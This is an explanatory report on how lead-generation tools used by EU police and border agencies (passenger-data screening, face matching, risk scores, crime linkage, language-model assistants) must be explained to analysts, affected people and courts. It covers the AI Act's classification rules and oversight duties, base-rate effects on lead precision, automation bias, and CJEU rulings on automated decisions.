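# Explaining machine-suggested leads to police and border analysts: legal duties, explanation formats and effects on judgement

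## What lead-generation tools produce and what it means to explain it

Lead-generation tools are programs that rank, score or match records to help police and border agencies decide whom, what or where to look into. Their output is a lead, a suggestion that a person, place, case or record deserves a closer look. A lead is neither evidence nor a decision. The analyst, meaning the police or border employee who receives the lead, decides whether to pursue it, pass it on or drop it. Many newer tools rely on machine learning, in which software derives the selection rule from past cases instead of developers writing it by hand, and the resulting rule can be hard for anyone to read. An explanation is information shown with an output about why the tool produced it. For some classes of tool, EU law requires that users be able to interpret the output, and computer scientists have developed many methods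 to help them do so. Only a few small studies have tested how explanations affect the judgement of police officers and analysts.

### From records to leads

Lead-generation tools use whatever data an agency holds or can obtain, such as crime reports, bookings, camera images, phone records and travel records. They may produce a score, a ranked list, a match with a known record or a proposed link between two cases.

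Airline passenger screening is a well-documented example. Under the PNR Directive, a 2016 EU law on passenger name records, airlines send booking data to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a ruling on the directive by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), lists what the bookings contain: names, travel dates and itinerary, tickets, the people checked in under the same booking number, contact and payment details, baggage and general remarks. The unit's software compares this data with databases of wanted people and objects, and with "pre-determined criteria", which practitioners also call targeting rules.

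The European Commission (2020), reviewing the directive, gave examples of such rules. One picks out passengers on a route common in drug trafficking who bought their ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. Others look for bookings through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, routes longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, or luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. Plenty of innocent people match these descriptions, so an analyst must review every match by hand before anything goes to the police or customs. For a database match, the analyst usually has to check mainly that the passenger is the person listed, since two people can share a name, whereas for a rule match the analyst knows who the passenger is and has to judge whether the pattern is grounds for suspicion. In one case the Commission described, a rule flagged a passenger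 as possibly heading for a terrorist training camp. The travel history then showed many earlier trips to the same place, with attempts to hide the final destination, and the authorities later confirmed the person's part in a violent extremist organisation.

The German federal government's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, reports that the national system processed data on 176.9 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. Comparison with databases opened 242,427 cases and comparison with patterns 4,615. Analysts passed on 100,406 of these, about 41%. The government also counted 76,204 referrals that rested on alerts for objects, not persons. Officers at the airports acted on 12,819 alerts for persons, 1,556 of them for arrest. Patterns accounted for under 2% of the cases, but those are the cases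 in which an analyst most needs to know why the software picked someone out. The government did not report how many of the pattern cases survived review.

Face matching works similarly. *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026) describes the system at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. An investigator submits an image from a surveillance camera or phone, and the software encodes the facial features and compares them with 7.6 million photographs of 5.4 million people. It returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, which at least two photographic experts then check. The similarity value measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. In 2025, criminal investigation departments ran 313,500 searches, which led to 1,833 identifications and about 22,000 "investigative leads", meaning similarities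 or anomalies short of a direct hit.

The Federal Police, using the same system, identified 5,328 people in roughly 30,000 searches, or more than one in six, compared with one in 171 for the criminal investigators. These counts may include repeated searches, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain it. A better explanation, suggested by the article, is that the Federal Police mainly use the system for migration control at the borders, and more than half of the people in the database are asylum seekers or rejected applicants. How often a tool finds someone depends heavily on whom its users are looking for and who is in the records.

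### The main families of tool

Place forecasts use records of past offences to estimate where and when crimes such as burglary are likely, and a commander decides where to send patrols. Risk scores for people estimate how likely someone is to offend or become a victim of crime. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) mentions police systems that pick out potential young offenders and others that analyse vehicle movements.

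The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will extend risk assessment to far more travellers by screening visa-exempt visitors before they set out. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, software checks each application against several databases, a profiling tool and a watchlist, and a national unit reviews any match by hand. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, a chapter of the governing EU regulation, defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling" that compares applications with risk indicators. A unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets those indicators. The start date is uncertain. In the summer of 2026, The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme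 after website changes* reported that the official website had dropped its promise of a launch in the last quarter of the year.

Crime linkage tools compare offences by method, place, time and sometimes forensic traces, and flag those that the same offender may have committed. The analyst then reads the case files side by side. Face matching, as in the German system, flags images that may show the same person. Network search links people through calls, payments or shared addresses, and text search ranks documents by relevance to a query.

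Assistants built on language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text, belong with the search tools. An analyst can ask one to summarise a case file or find contradictions between two statements. These assistants pose an unusual difficulty because they will give fluent reasons for an answer on request, but those reasons are also generated text and may have little to do with how the assistant produced the answer.

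### What an explanation is not

Disclosing a tool's code is different from explaining the tool. An agency could hand over a program's full code and every number in a trained model and still leave an analyst unable to work out why it flagged a particular traveller. Authorities can also explain a tool without disclosing its code. The CJEU held that they must enable a passenger to understand how the criteria and the programs work, but need not show them to the passenger during the administrative procedure.

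Some models are simple enough to read directly. A rule that selects late cash bookings on a certain route needs no separate explanation, because anyone who reads it can see which conditions the passenger met. People can't read a model that combines hundreds of inputs in this way, so developers have to construct an explanation, which may misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. A readable rule shown in full is always faithful, though it may still be a poor way to select passengers.

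The CJEU warned that opaque technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had arrived at a match, which would undermine both the analyst's review and the passenger's ability to go to court. It also held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change those criteria without human intervention or review. It is disputed how much machine learning this still allows. Verfassungsblog (2023) called the passage ambiguous and took it to allow learned criteria only under very strict conditions. One possible arrangement is for software to propose a risk profile and for people to approve it before use. *AI in CRRS in the context of ETIAS and revised VIS* (2022), an EU study of AI for profiling travellers, lists a requirement to review and validate each risk profile after it has been identified.

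It is easy to confuse explaining a lead with justifying action on it. An explanation tells the analyst what the tool responded to. "The system flagged this passenger because she paid cash, booked late and flew from this airport" may be a complete and faithful account of the match but give nobody grounds to detain her. Those grounds have to come from the facts of the case, and the analyst has to be able to state them without relying on the tool's authority. The CJEU required units to hold back a match when the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion. Conversely, an officer who finds a valid arrest warrant has grounds to act even if the software had a poor reason for flagging the traveller.

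### Four audiences

Selten and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how a system works in general, from local ones, which account for a single output. Which kind is useful depends on who is asking.

An analyst reviewing a case mostly needs a local explanation, which shows which facts in the record drove the output, so the analyst can check them, and what information the tool could not access. For passenger data, the CJEU required clear and objective review criteria that let analysts verify whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the processing was free of discrimination.

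*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with twelve investigators from three teams at one British agency about what they wanted from such tools. The resulting requirements included a summary report giving reasons for the output and a score for how likely it was to be correct. One participant wanted the tool to indicate when its output was uncertain, and another complained that existing tools generate many false positives. The agency allowed no recordings, so the findings rest on the researchers' notes. They show what a small group wanted but are not evidence that these features would improve the group's decisions.

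Supervisors and auditors look for patterns across many cases. A single explanation, even an accurate one, cannot show that a rule mainly affects one ethnic group or that analysts approve nearly every match. To find such patterns, an auditor needs the criteria, the databases and a record of what analysts did with the matches. The CJEU therefore required units to document their processing, including individual reviews, and to give their data protection officer access to the criteria and databases.

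The person affected needs to understand enough of how the system works to decide whether to challenge what happened. If the case goes to court, the standard is much higher. Under the CJEU's ruling, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision, including the criteria and how the programs that apply them work. The person concerned must be able to do the same, except where state security is under threat. A short note that serves an analyst well would not be enough for the judges.

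### Trust, reliance and two kinds of bias

Trust is an analyst's attitude towards a tool, while reliance is what the analyst does with its output. An officer may distrust a system and still follow it, because the caseload is heavy or because ignoring a flag could look bad later. Selten and colleagues distinguished the two in their experiment with Dutch police officers, and treated the link between finding a recommendation trustworthy and following it as a hypothesis to test. A survey in which analysts say they like an explanation therefore does not show whether it changed any of their decisions.

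What matters is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

| | Analyst follows the lead | Analyst rejects the lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a case of real interest goes unexamined |
| **Tool wrong** | Over-reliance: an innocent person comes under scrutiny, or time goes to waste | Appropriate reliance |

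*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), a book chapter that draws on research at the Netherlands Police Lab for Artificial Intelligence, adds the option of cross-checking a recommendation before following or rejecting it. This is often sensible because people handling a new lead don't know which row of the table applies, and their agencies may not find out afterwards. The European Commission reported that in some member states the authorities receiving passenger leads gave the units little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. Without feedback, a unit cannot count how often it relied too heavily on the tool. The table also leaves out everyone the tool failed to flag.

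Two well-known biases cause analysts to misjudge a tool's suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept what fits one's existing view and discount what does not. When the tool agrees with the analyst's hunch, both biases lead the analyst to accept the suggestion, so an observer cannot tell them apart. When the tool contradicts the hunch, an analyst prone to automation bias defers to the machine, while one prone to confirmation bias ignores it. Slowing analysts down and requiring independent evidence should help against automation bias, but analysts prone to confirmation bias may use the extra time to look for more support for what they already believe.

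### Why most leads can be wrong

Suppose 1,000,000 travellers pass through a screening system and 100 of them are of real interest. The base rate, the share of screened cases that are of real interest, is then 0.01%. The tool performs well, flagging 80% of those 100 travellers and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else.

It finds 80 of the 100 and misses 20. From the other 999,900 travellers it wrongly flags 0.1%, or about 1,000 people. The analysts receive some 1,080 leads, of which 80 are right:

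80 / (80 + 1,000) ≈ 7.4%

This figure is the tool's precision, the share of its leads that turn out to be right. A supplier could truthfully advertise the same tool as 99.9% accurate, because it classifies all but about 1,020 of the million travellers correctly. The leads are still useful, because a flagged traveller is about 740 times as likely to be of interest as one picked at random, but that traveller is almost certainly innocent.

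Finding more of the 100 barely improves precision. A tool that found all 100 with the same false-flag rate would reach a precision of only 9.1%. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% instead would raise precision to about 44%.

Real passenger screening has had similar results. The CJEU noted that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people identified by automated processing were wrong matches. The European Commission's published rates roughly agree. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers and the units passed on 0.04%, so reviewers dropped 84% of the matches. In 2019 the rates were 0.59% and 0.11%, so reviewers dropped 81%, slightly under five in six. These figures combine database matches with rule matches, and a lead that a reviewer passes on may still come to nothing.

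An explanation does not by itself improve such odds. All 1,080 travellers in the example met the tool's conditions, so each flag has a true explanation, which will often sound much the same for the 1,000 wrong leads as for the 80 right ones. Suppose analysts without explanations follow half of all leads, right and wrong alike. They pursue 40 people of real interest and 500 others. If explanations then make every lead look convincing and analysts follow 90%, they pursue 72 people of interest and 900 others. That adds 32 right leads and 400 wrong ones, and the precision of the leads they pursue stays at 7.4%.

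Suppose an explanation helped analysts tell right leads from wrong ones, so that they still followed 90% of the right leads but only 10% of the wrong ones. They would pursue the same 72 people of interest and just 100 others, a precision of about 42%. To help analysts make that distinction, the display has to give them something to check and some reason to doubt the lead, such as the ordinary circumstances that would account for a late cash booking. It could also show the score that the British investigators asked for, which would be 7% for an average lead from this tool.

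## Working out which EU rules apply and what the analyst must be told

An agency's duties to its analysts depend mainly on how the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies the lead-generation tool, and EU law does not require every such tool to give analysts something to check. The Act bans a few uses of artificial intelligence, imposes strict design and use duties on high-risk systems, and places few duties on most other software. The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. A police force that buys a risk-scoring tool is a deployer, while one that builds its own and puts it into service under its own name is also the provider.

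A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, as the provider defines it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates the possible purposes with many examples from policing and border control. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reported that it would take comments until 23 June. The guidelines page offers only the draft for download, so the examples may still change, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

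Some lead-generation software falls outside the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only execute rules written entirely by people. A targeting rule written by an officer, such as the one for late cash bookings on a trafficking route, is probably not an AI system when used alone.

### Uses that the Act bans

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission reads this as requiring an existing reasonable suspicion about the person.

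Whether the ban applies can therefore depend more on the order of events than on the model. In one example in the draft, police detain young suspects, then use a program to score how likely each is to reoffend. This is high-risk but not banned, because the detention rests on verifiable facts. If the police ran the same program on every teenager in a district, without a crime to connect them to, the ban would probably apply. The systems for identifying potential young offenders that Selten and colleagues mention would have to pass this test.

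In a harder example, a child is missing and a tool identifies potential suspects among people in the neighbourhood who are on the sex offenders' register, using their movements and the kinds of children they abused before. The European Commission accepts that this is profiling but classes it as high-risk, since past offences "and other verifiable facts" support the assessment. This reasoning depends heavily on the other facts, because past convictions alone do not tie anyone to a new disappearance.

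The draft is unclear about whether the high-risk entry on reoffending scores covers tools that rely only on a person's criminal record. One sentence excludes them, but two sentences later, assessing past criminal behaviour seems to be enough by itself to put a tool in that entry. A provider would be unwise to build a product that relies on the exclusion.

### Uses on the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and the list is exhaustive. Points 1, 6 and 7 matter most to police and border agencies.

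Point 1 includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission includes searches of recorded camera footage after a crime, so the face-matching system at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office almost certainly qualifies. A passport gate that only checks whether a traveller's face matches the photo in the passport chip does not qualify, but one that also compares the face with a criminal database does. Live identification by police in public places is subject to a separate ban with narrow exceptions.

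Point 6 covers five law-enforcement uses:

- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- lie detectors and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending
- profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime

Point 7 covers lie detectors used in migration and border control, risk assessments of people who want to enter or have entered a member state, tools that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and tools that detect, recognise or identify people. Which rules apply depends more on an agency's task than on its name. For example, customs officers are doing law enforcement when they investigate smuggling, but not when they process import declarations.

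Whether a police tool is listed as high-risk depends mostly on whether its output concerns a person. According to the European Commission, a program that sorts social media users by their posts and networks and flags possible extremists is high-risk. One that detects suspicious patterns in bank transactions is not, unless it also uses personal details to build profiles of the account holders. Video software that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance is not listed either, as long as it doesn't identify anyone. All of these tools can direct an officer to a particular person, but the duties to the analyst apply to only some of them.

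Having a human make the decision does not take a tool off the list. The European Commission says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". If it did, the list would cover no lead-generation tools, since every lead by definition goes to a human.

### The exemption, and how profiling rules it out

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

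Few lead-generation tools will qualify, because they rank, score and match, and the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly. Software that files scanned visa documents into fixed folders performs a narrow procedural task. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or gives them a score or rank, probably does more than that. Producing a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does not count as preparatory work either.

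The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list, however minor its task. A tool that processes personal data is profiling if it evaluates something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. This includes a tool that puts a risk flag on a named traveller, even if the flag comes from statistics about a group the traveller belongs to. A customs tool that uses a shipment's container number, route and payment method to estimate whether it breaks import rules does not evaluate a person.

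Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts that would each fall outside it. The European Commission gives the example of an AI module that calculates overstay rates by route and season, joined to a rules engine that applies those rates to named travellers. The module produces only aggregate statistics and the rules engine is not AI, but the combination is high-risk because together they select people for further checks. The same reasoning would cover software that learns a risk profile from data, even if officers approve the profile before a simple program applies it.

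The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons, including why the system does not profile people, and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, simplified registration but kept it mandatory. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database before buying a tool. That check may be of little use for police and border tools, because the Act puts their entries in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can read. A force should ask the supplier for the written assessment instead.

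### National security

The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever body uses them. Strictly, this question of scope comes before the others, but the exclusion seldom covers a police tool, because such tools rarely serve those purposes exclusively.

The European Commission gives the example of a system meant for both the police and an intelligence service. The system is high-risk, and the provider has to design it accordingly, but the intelligence service does not have the duties of a deployer. The Act would therefore require training and the authority to overrule the tool for a police analyst, but not for an intelligence analyst using the same system. The exclusion does not cover an intelligence service's use of AI for law-enforcement tasks.

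### Four tools taken through the steps

**A burglary forecast for neighbourhoods** falls outside the ban because it concerns places, not people. The European Commission also puts systems "predicting locations and timeframes of likely crimes" outside point 6, giving burglary risk in a neighbourhood as an example, as long as nothing links the prediction to identifiable individuals. The provider therefore needs no exemption, and the commander who decides where to send patrols has no right under the Act to an interpretable output, even though the forecast may affect people who live in the flagged streets. This is less certain for very fine forecasts. The draft's border chapter warns that data at a low level of aggregation can still be personal data, which could be the case for a map square containing a single house.

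Under the draft, point 6 does not cover a crime-linkage tool that compares time, place, method and descriptions of suspects and victims across case files and suggests which offences belong to one series. Its outputs are alerts, "crime link hypotheses" and forecasts that do not point to a particular individual. Linking cases through biometric samples is not biometric identification as long as the aim is not to establish who someone is. The tool falls under point 6 once it names a likely offender, because the European Commission treats singling out potential suspects from personal data as profiling under that point. This distinction is thin in practice, because if someone has already been convicted of one of the linked burglaries, the link points to that person even if the software does not name them.

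**A traveller risk score** is the clearest case. Point 7 covers a score that border guards use to decide whether to send someone for second-line checks. It also covers a flag that a travel-authorisation system raises by applying screening rules to an application. When police use a score to look for traffickers in passenger data, the profiling entry in point 6 fits as well. The exemption does not apply, because the score evaluates a named person.

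It remains unclear whether the ban in Article 5(1)(d) applies. A score for the risk of overstaying a visa usually does not predict a crime, but a score for drug trafficking may. The European Commission says the ban may cover tools that predict future criminal behaviour at borders, for example from gaze or speech, but it does not say whether the ban covers a trafficking score based only on booking patterns. The provider of such a tool would need to show that something other than the profile supports each assessment, and there may be no other support before the analyst's review.

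Systems that make the same calculation can also be classified differently if their intended purposes differ. In one example in the draft, software reads number plates, detects that a journey took abnormally long and alerts guards that a named traveller may be an irregular migrant. This use is high-risk. In another, software detects the same thing but sends the vehicle to a secondary lane for a technical inspection. This use is not on the high-risk list, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. The European Commission insists that providers use the output strictly for vehicles, but the distinction still gives them a reason to describe a lead about a person as a lead about a car.

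How a search assistant that summarises files is classified depends on what else it does. The draft keeps search, translation, transcription, document clustering and timeline reconstruction outside the police entry on evaluating evidence, but does not mention summaries of police files there. The closest guidance is about migration, where the European Commission would exempt "neutral summaries" of interviews that neither advise on next steps nor suggest an outcome. A tool loses that exemption if it adds elements that were not in the applicant's statements, which language models sometimes do by mistake. Classification follows the intended purpose, so an occasional invention presumably would not change it, but a provider that knows its summaries are unreliable will struggle to call them neutral.

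An assistant that looks for contradictions between two witness statements is high-risk, because assessing whether statements are internally consistent counts as evaluating the reliability of evidence. Showing word-for-word differences between two statements, without judging whether they matter, can still qualify for an exemption in migration cases. The European Commission also says that an integrated assistant that steers the examination of an application is not exempt just because some of its functions are harmless. If the same logic holds for the police, a single credibility-checking feature would bring the entire assistant under the high-risk rules. A force that uses a general-purpose chatbot to check statements for contradictions may become the provider, because the Act treats a body that changes a system's purpose in this way as a provider.

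| Tool | Article 5(1)(d) ban | Annex III | Exemption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary forecast | No, it predicts places | Not listed | Not needed | Not high-risk |
| Crime-linkage tool | No, if it names nobody | Not listed | Not needed | Not high-risk until it points to a person |
| Traveller risk score | Possible, if it predicts crime solely from a profile | Point 7, or point 6 for police use | Unavailable, because it profiles | High-risk |
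| Search assistant | No | Depends on its functions | Possible for neutral summaries | High-risk if it judges evidence |

### What the provider must supply

For a high-risk system, Article 13 requires a design "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or endanger people's rights. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

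Where applicable, Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and to include information that enables the deployer to interpret that output. The instructions go to the agency, and Article 13 gives the individual analyst no right to see them.

Article 13 requires the provider to state the tool's accuracy metrics but does not say which ones, so the supplier in the traveller-screening example could quote its 99.9% accuracy and leave out precision. Analysts most need to know the precision at their own agency's base rate, which a supplier that has tested the tool only on a balanced sample may not know. Agencies can ask for this figure in the contract.

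Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act describes only the purposes of logging, such as spotting risks and monitoring operation. It does not expressly require a record of which explanation the analyst saw, whether they followed the lead, or their reasons.

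### What the analyst must be able to do

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system while it is in use. For a lead-generation tool that will usually include the analyst. The provider has to build in oversight measures where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the agency to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these must enable the overseer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
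- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, such as those that generate leads. No equivalent clause covers confirmation bias, so the wording does not cover an analyst who accepts a flag because it fits an earlier hunch, though the resulting mistake may be the same.

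The Act has an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, which bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent and trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Agencies use such systems most in these fields, so national legislatures could remove much of the protection. The German face-matching procedure already includes a double check. The separate verifications need not be very independent, since the preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two verifiers. The rule doesn't cover traveller risk scores or other leads that come from profiling.

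### What the agency must do

Under Article 26 the agency has to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Analysts need authority they can use in practice. If they need a supervisor's signature to drop a flag but not to pass it on, they have a good reason never to disregard the tool, even though they formally can. Support presumably includes time, though the Act doesn't limit how many leads one person may handle.

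The agency must also monitor how the system works, tell the provider about problems and keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Law-enforcement agencies do not have to hand over sensitive operational data as part of this monitoring. This exemption is understandable, but passenger data units already receive little feedback from the authorities that act on their leads, and a provider without outcome data will struggle to find out which explanations misled people. The police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the result of a face search in recorded footage.

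Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems on the list. The assessment describes how and how often the agency will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how human oversight will work and what the agency will do if harm occurs. It is the natural place for a force to record how many leads each analyst will review and what the display will show. The Act does not require the assessment to include evidence that the oversight arrangements work.

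Since 2025 the Act has also imposed a general duty on AI literacy, which covers even tools that are not high-risk, including the burglary forecast. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, taking account of the staff's knowledge and the context of use, but they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A short course might satisfy this duty, but it is very unlikely to satisfy Article 26 for an analyst who oversees a risk score.

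### What the text leaves open

None of these articles specifies an explanation method. A provider may use feature attributions, which give each input a share of the score, counterfactual explanations, which show what change would have altered the output, a readable model, or something else. The articles also don't explicitly require evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model or that it improves anyone's decisions.

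It is unclear whether Article 13 of the Act requires an explanation for each lead. On a lenient reading, the provider can comply by supplying general instructions, accuracy figures and a guide to what the scores mean, because the clause on explaining outputs applies only "where applicable". On a stricter reading, each lead needs its own explanation, because an analyst who receives only a score of 83 for a traveller cannot usefully interpret it, however good the manual is. The stricter reading seems better for leads about people, since the general duty to make output interpretable is not limited to cases "where applicable". There is less doubt about passenger data, because the CJEU separately requires criteria that let analysts verify each match. Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, does not determine what the analyst must see.

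Harmonised standards were supposed to fill in the technical detail. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard on transparency or human oversight from which to judge how much explanation is enough, and an agency buying a tool now has to write its own specification.

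### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and national supervision were delayed. The duties in Articles 12, 13, 14, 26 and 27 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The preamble to the amendments lists no changes to those articles for police and border tools. The postponement does not affect the ban in Article 5(1)(d), which already applies.

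The AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives existing systems more time to comply. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring those already in use into compliance. AI components of the EU's large databases, including the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System and ETIAS, must comply by 31 December 2030 if they entered service before 2 August 2027. The preamble to the 2026 amendments mentions no change to either final date.

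The European Parliament and Council clarified what counts as an existing system. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a model into service before the cut-off date, later units of the same type and model get the same grace period as long as the design stays the same. If a border agency bought a risk-scoring product shortly before the rules begin and a second agency installed the same product a year later, analysts at both might work until August 2030 without the protections of Articles 13 and 14.

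A significant design change ends the grace period early. This gives providers a reason not to add better explanations to old tools, since they would first have to work out whether the change triggers full compliance. The launch date of ETIAS is uncertain, and any of its AI components that first enter service after 1 August 2027 will not qualify for the extension for large databases.

### Does Article 14 assume that oversight works?

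One objection to Article 14 is that it regulates what overseers are able to do, not what they achieve. The provider must design a system so that a person can interpret, doubt and override its output. If analysts then approve nearly every flag, it is hard to identify a clause that anyone has broken. Being aware of a bias does not necessarily remove it, and experiments are needed to find out whether overseers catch errors.

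The European Commission considers lie detectors at the border high-risk even when an officer takes the final decision, because of the output's influence "due to overreliance and automation bias". The Act thus regulates these tools partly because human review is a weak check on them, yet it prescribes human review as one of the main safeguards. Responsibility may also fall on the wrong person. An agency can present the analyst as the safeguard when it introduces a tool, then blame the analyst for a mistake even if the caseload allowed only two minutes per lead.

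This is too narrow a reading of Article 14. The article requires that people can oversee the system effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a provider learns that trained analysts cannot tell right flags from wrong ones with the display it supplies, it can hardly claim to have met that requirement. Other articles also require risk management, suitable data, testing and an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider can't drop these because a human will look at the result. Removing the human would be worse. German analysts pass on fewer than half of the passenger cases they review, so their work evidently has a large effect, although nobody has published how often they are right.

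The reply is convincing in principle, but it depends on somebody measuring the effect of oversight, and the Act does not clearly make anyone responsible for that. The analysts who follow 90% of all leads, whether right or wrong, may have had the training, read the warning about automation bias and had full authority to reject leads. A supervisor would discover the problem only by comparing how often they followed leads that later proved right with how often they followed leads that proved wrong. That comparison needs a record of each decision and its outcome, which Article 12 does not expressly require.

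## Explaining a lead to the person affected and to a court

Most of the rights that EU law gives people against software arise only when a decision is made. A lead is a suggestion, so an agency can argue that the person affected has nothing to contest until an officer acts, and that the officer's action is an ordinary human decision. This argument is often correct, but it becomes doubtful where officers act on almost every lead they receive.

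### When a score counts as a decision

The main ruling on this question is a consumer credit case, the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

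The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Because the banks relied so heavily on the score, the CJEU held that calculating it was itself an automated decision about the applicant.

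The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a calculation that it alone understood, and the bank would have had the duty without the information. Police work is often divided in the same way. An analysis unit runs the software, and the officers who stop and search people may know nothing about the model.

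The Court set no percentage for how strongly someone must draw on a score. It relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. German passenger analysts pass on about 41% of the cases that the software opens, so a match alone hardly determines what they do. But when officers at a gate see a red or green signal and search 97 of every 100 travellers marked red, the red signal could itself be the decision under the SCHUFA reasoning, even though a human formally decides each time.

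Officers who examine each case properly would also agree often with an accurate tool, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that they accept its leads without checking them. A court would also want to know how long the officers spent on each case, what they looked at, and how often they dropped wrong leads.

How much a lead affects the person also matters. Detention is clearly a significant effect, but being asked two questions at a passport desk may not be. A lead that an analyst drops will seldom have a significant effect, even though the software profiled someone to produce it.

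### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, provides a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system on the high-risk list, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

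Human review does not remove the right to an explanation. If officers detain a traveller because of a risk score, she can ask for an explanation even if two analysts examined the score first. Article 86 does not entitle her to an explanation of a score that nobody acted on.

Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* compares the AI Act's wording with the GDPR's, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The difference could matter to someone the police have searched. An agency might satisfy the AI Act by saying that a score led to the referral and that an analyst then relied on the booking pattern, without explaining much about how the model calculated the score. But an answer that mentions only "a risk assessment" would hardly be meaningful.

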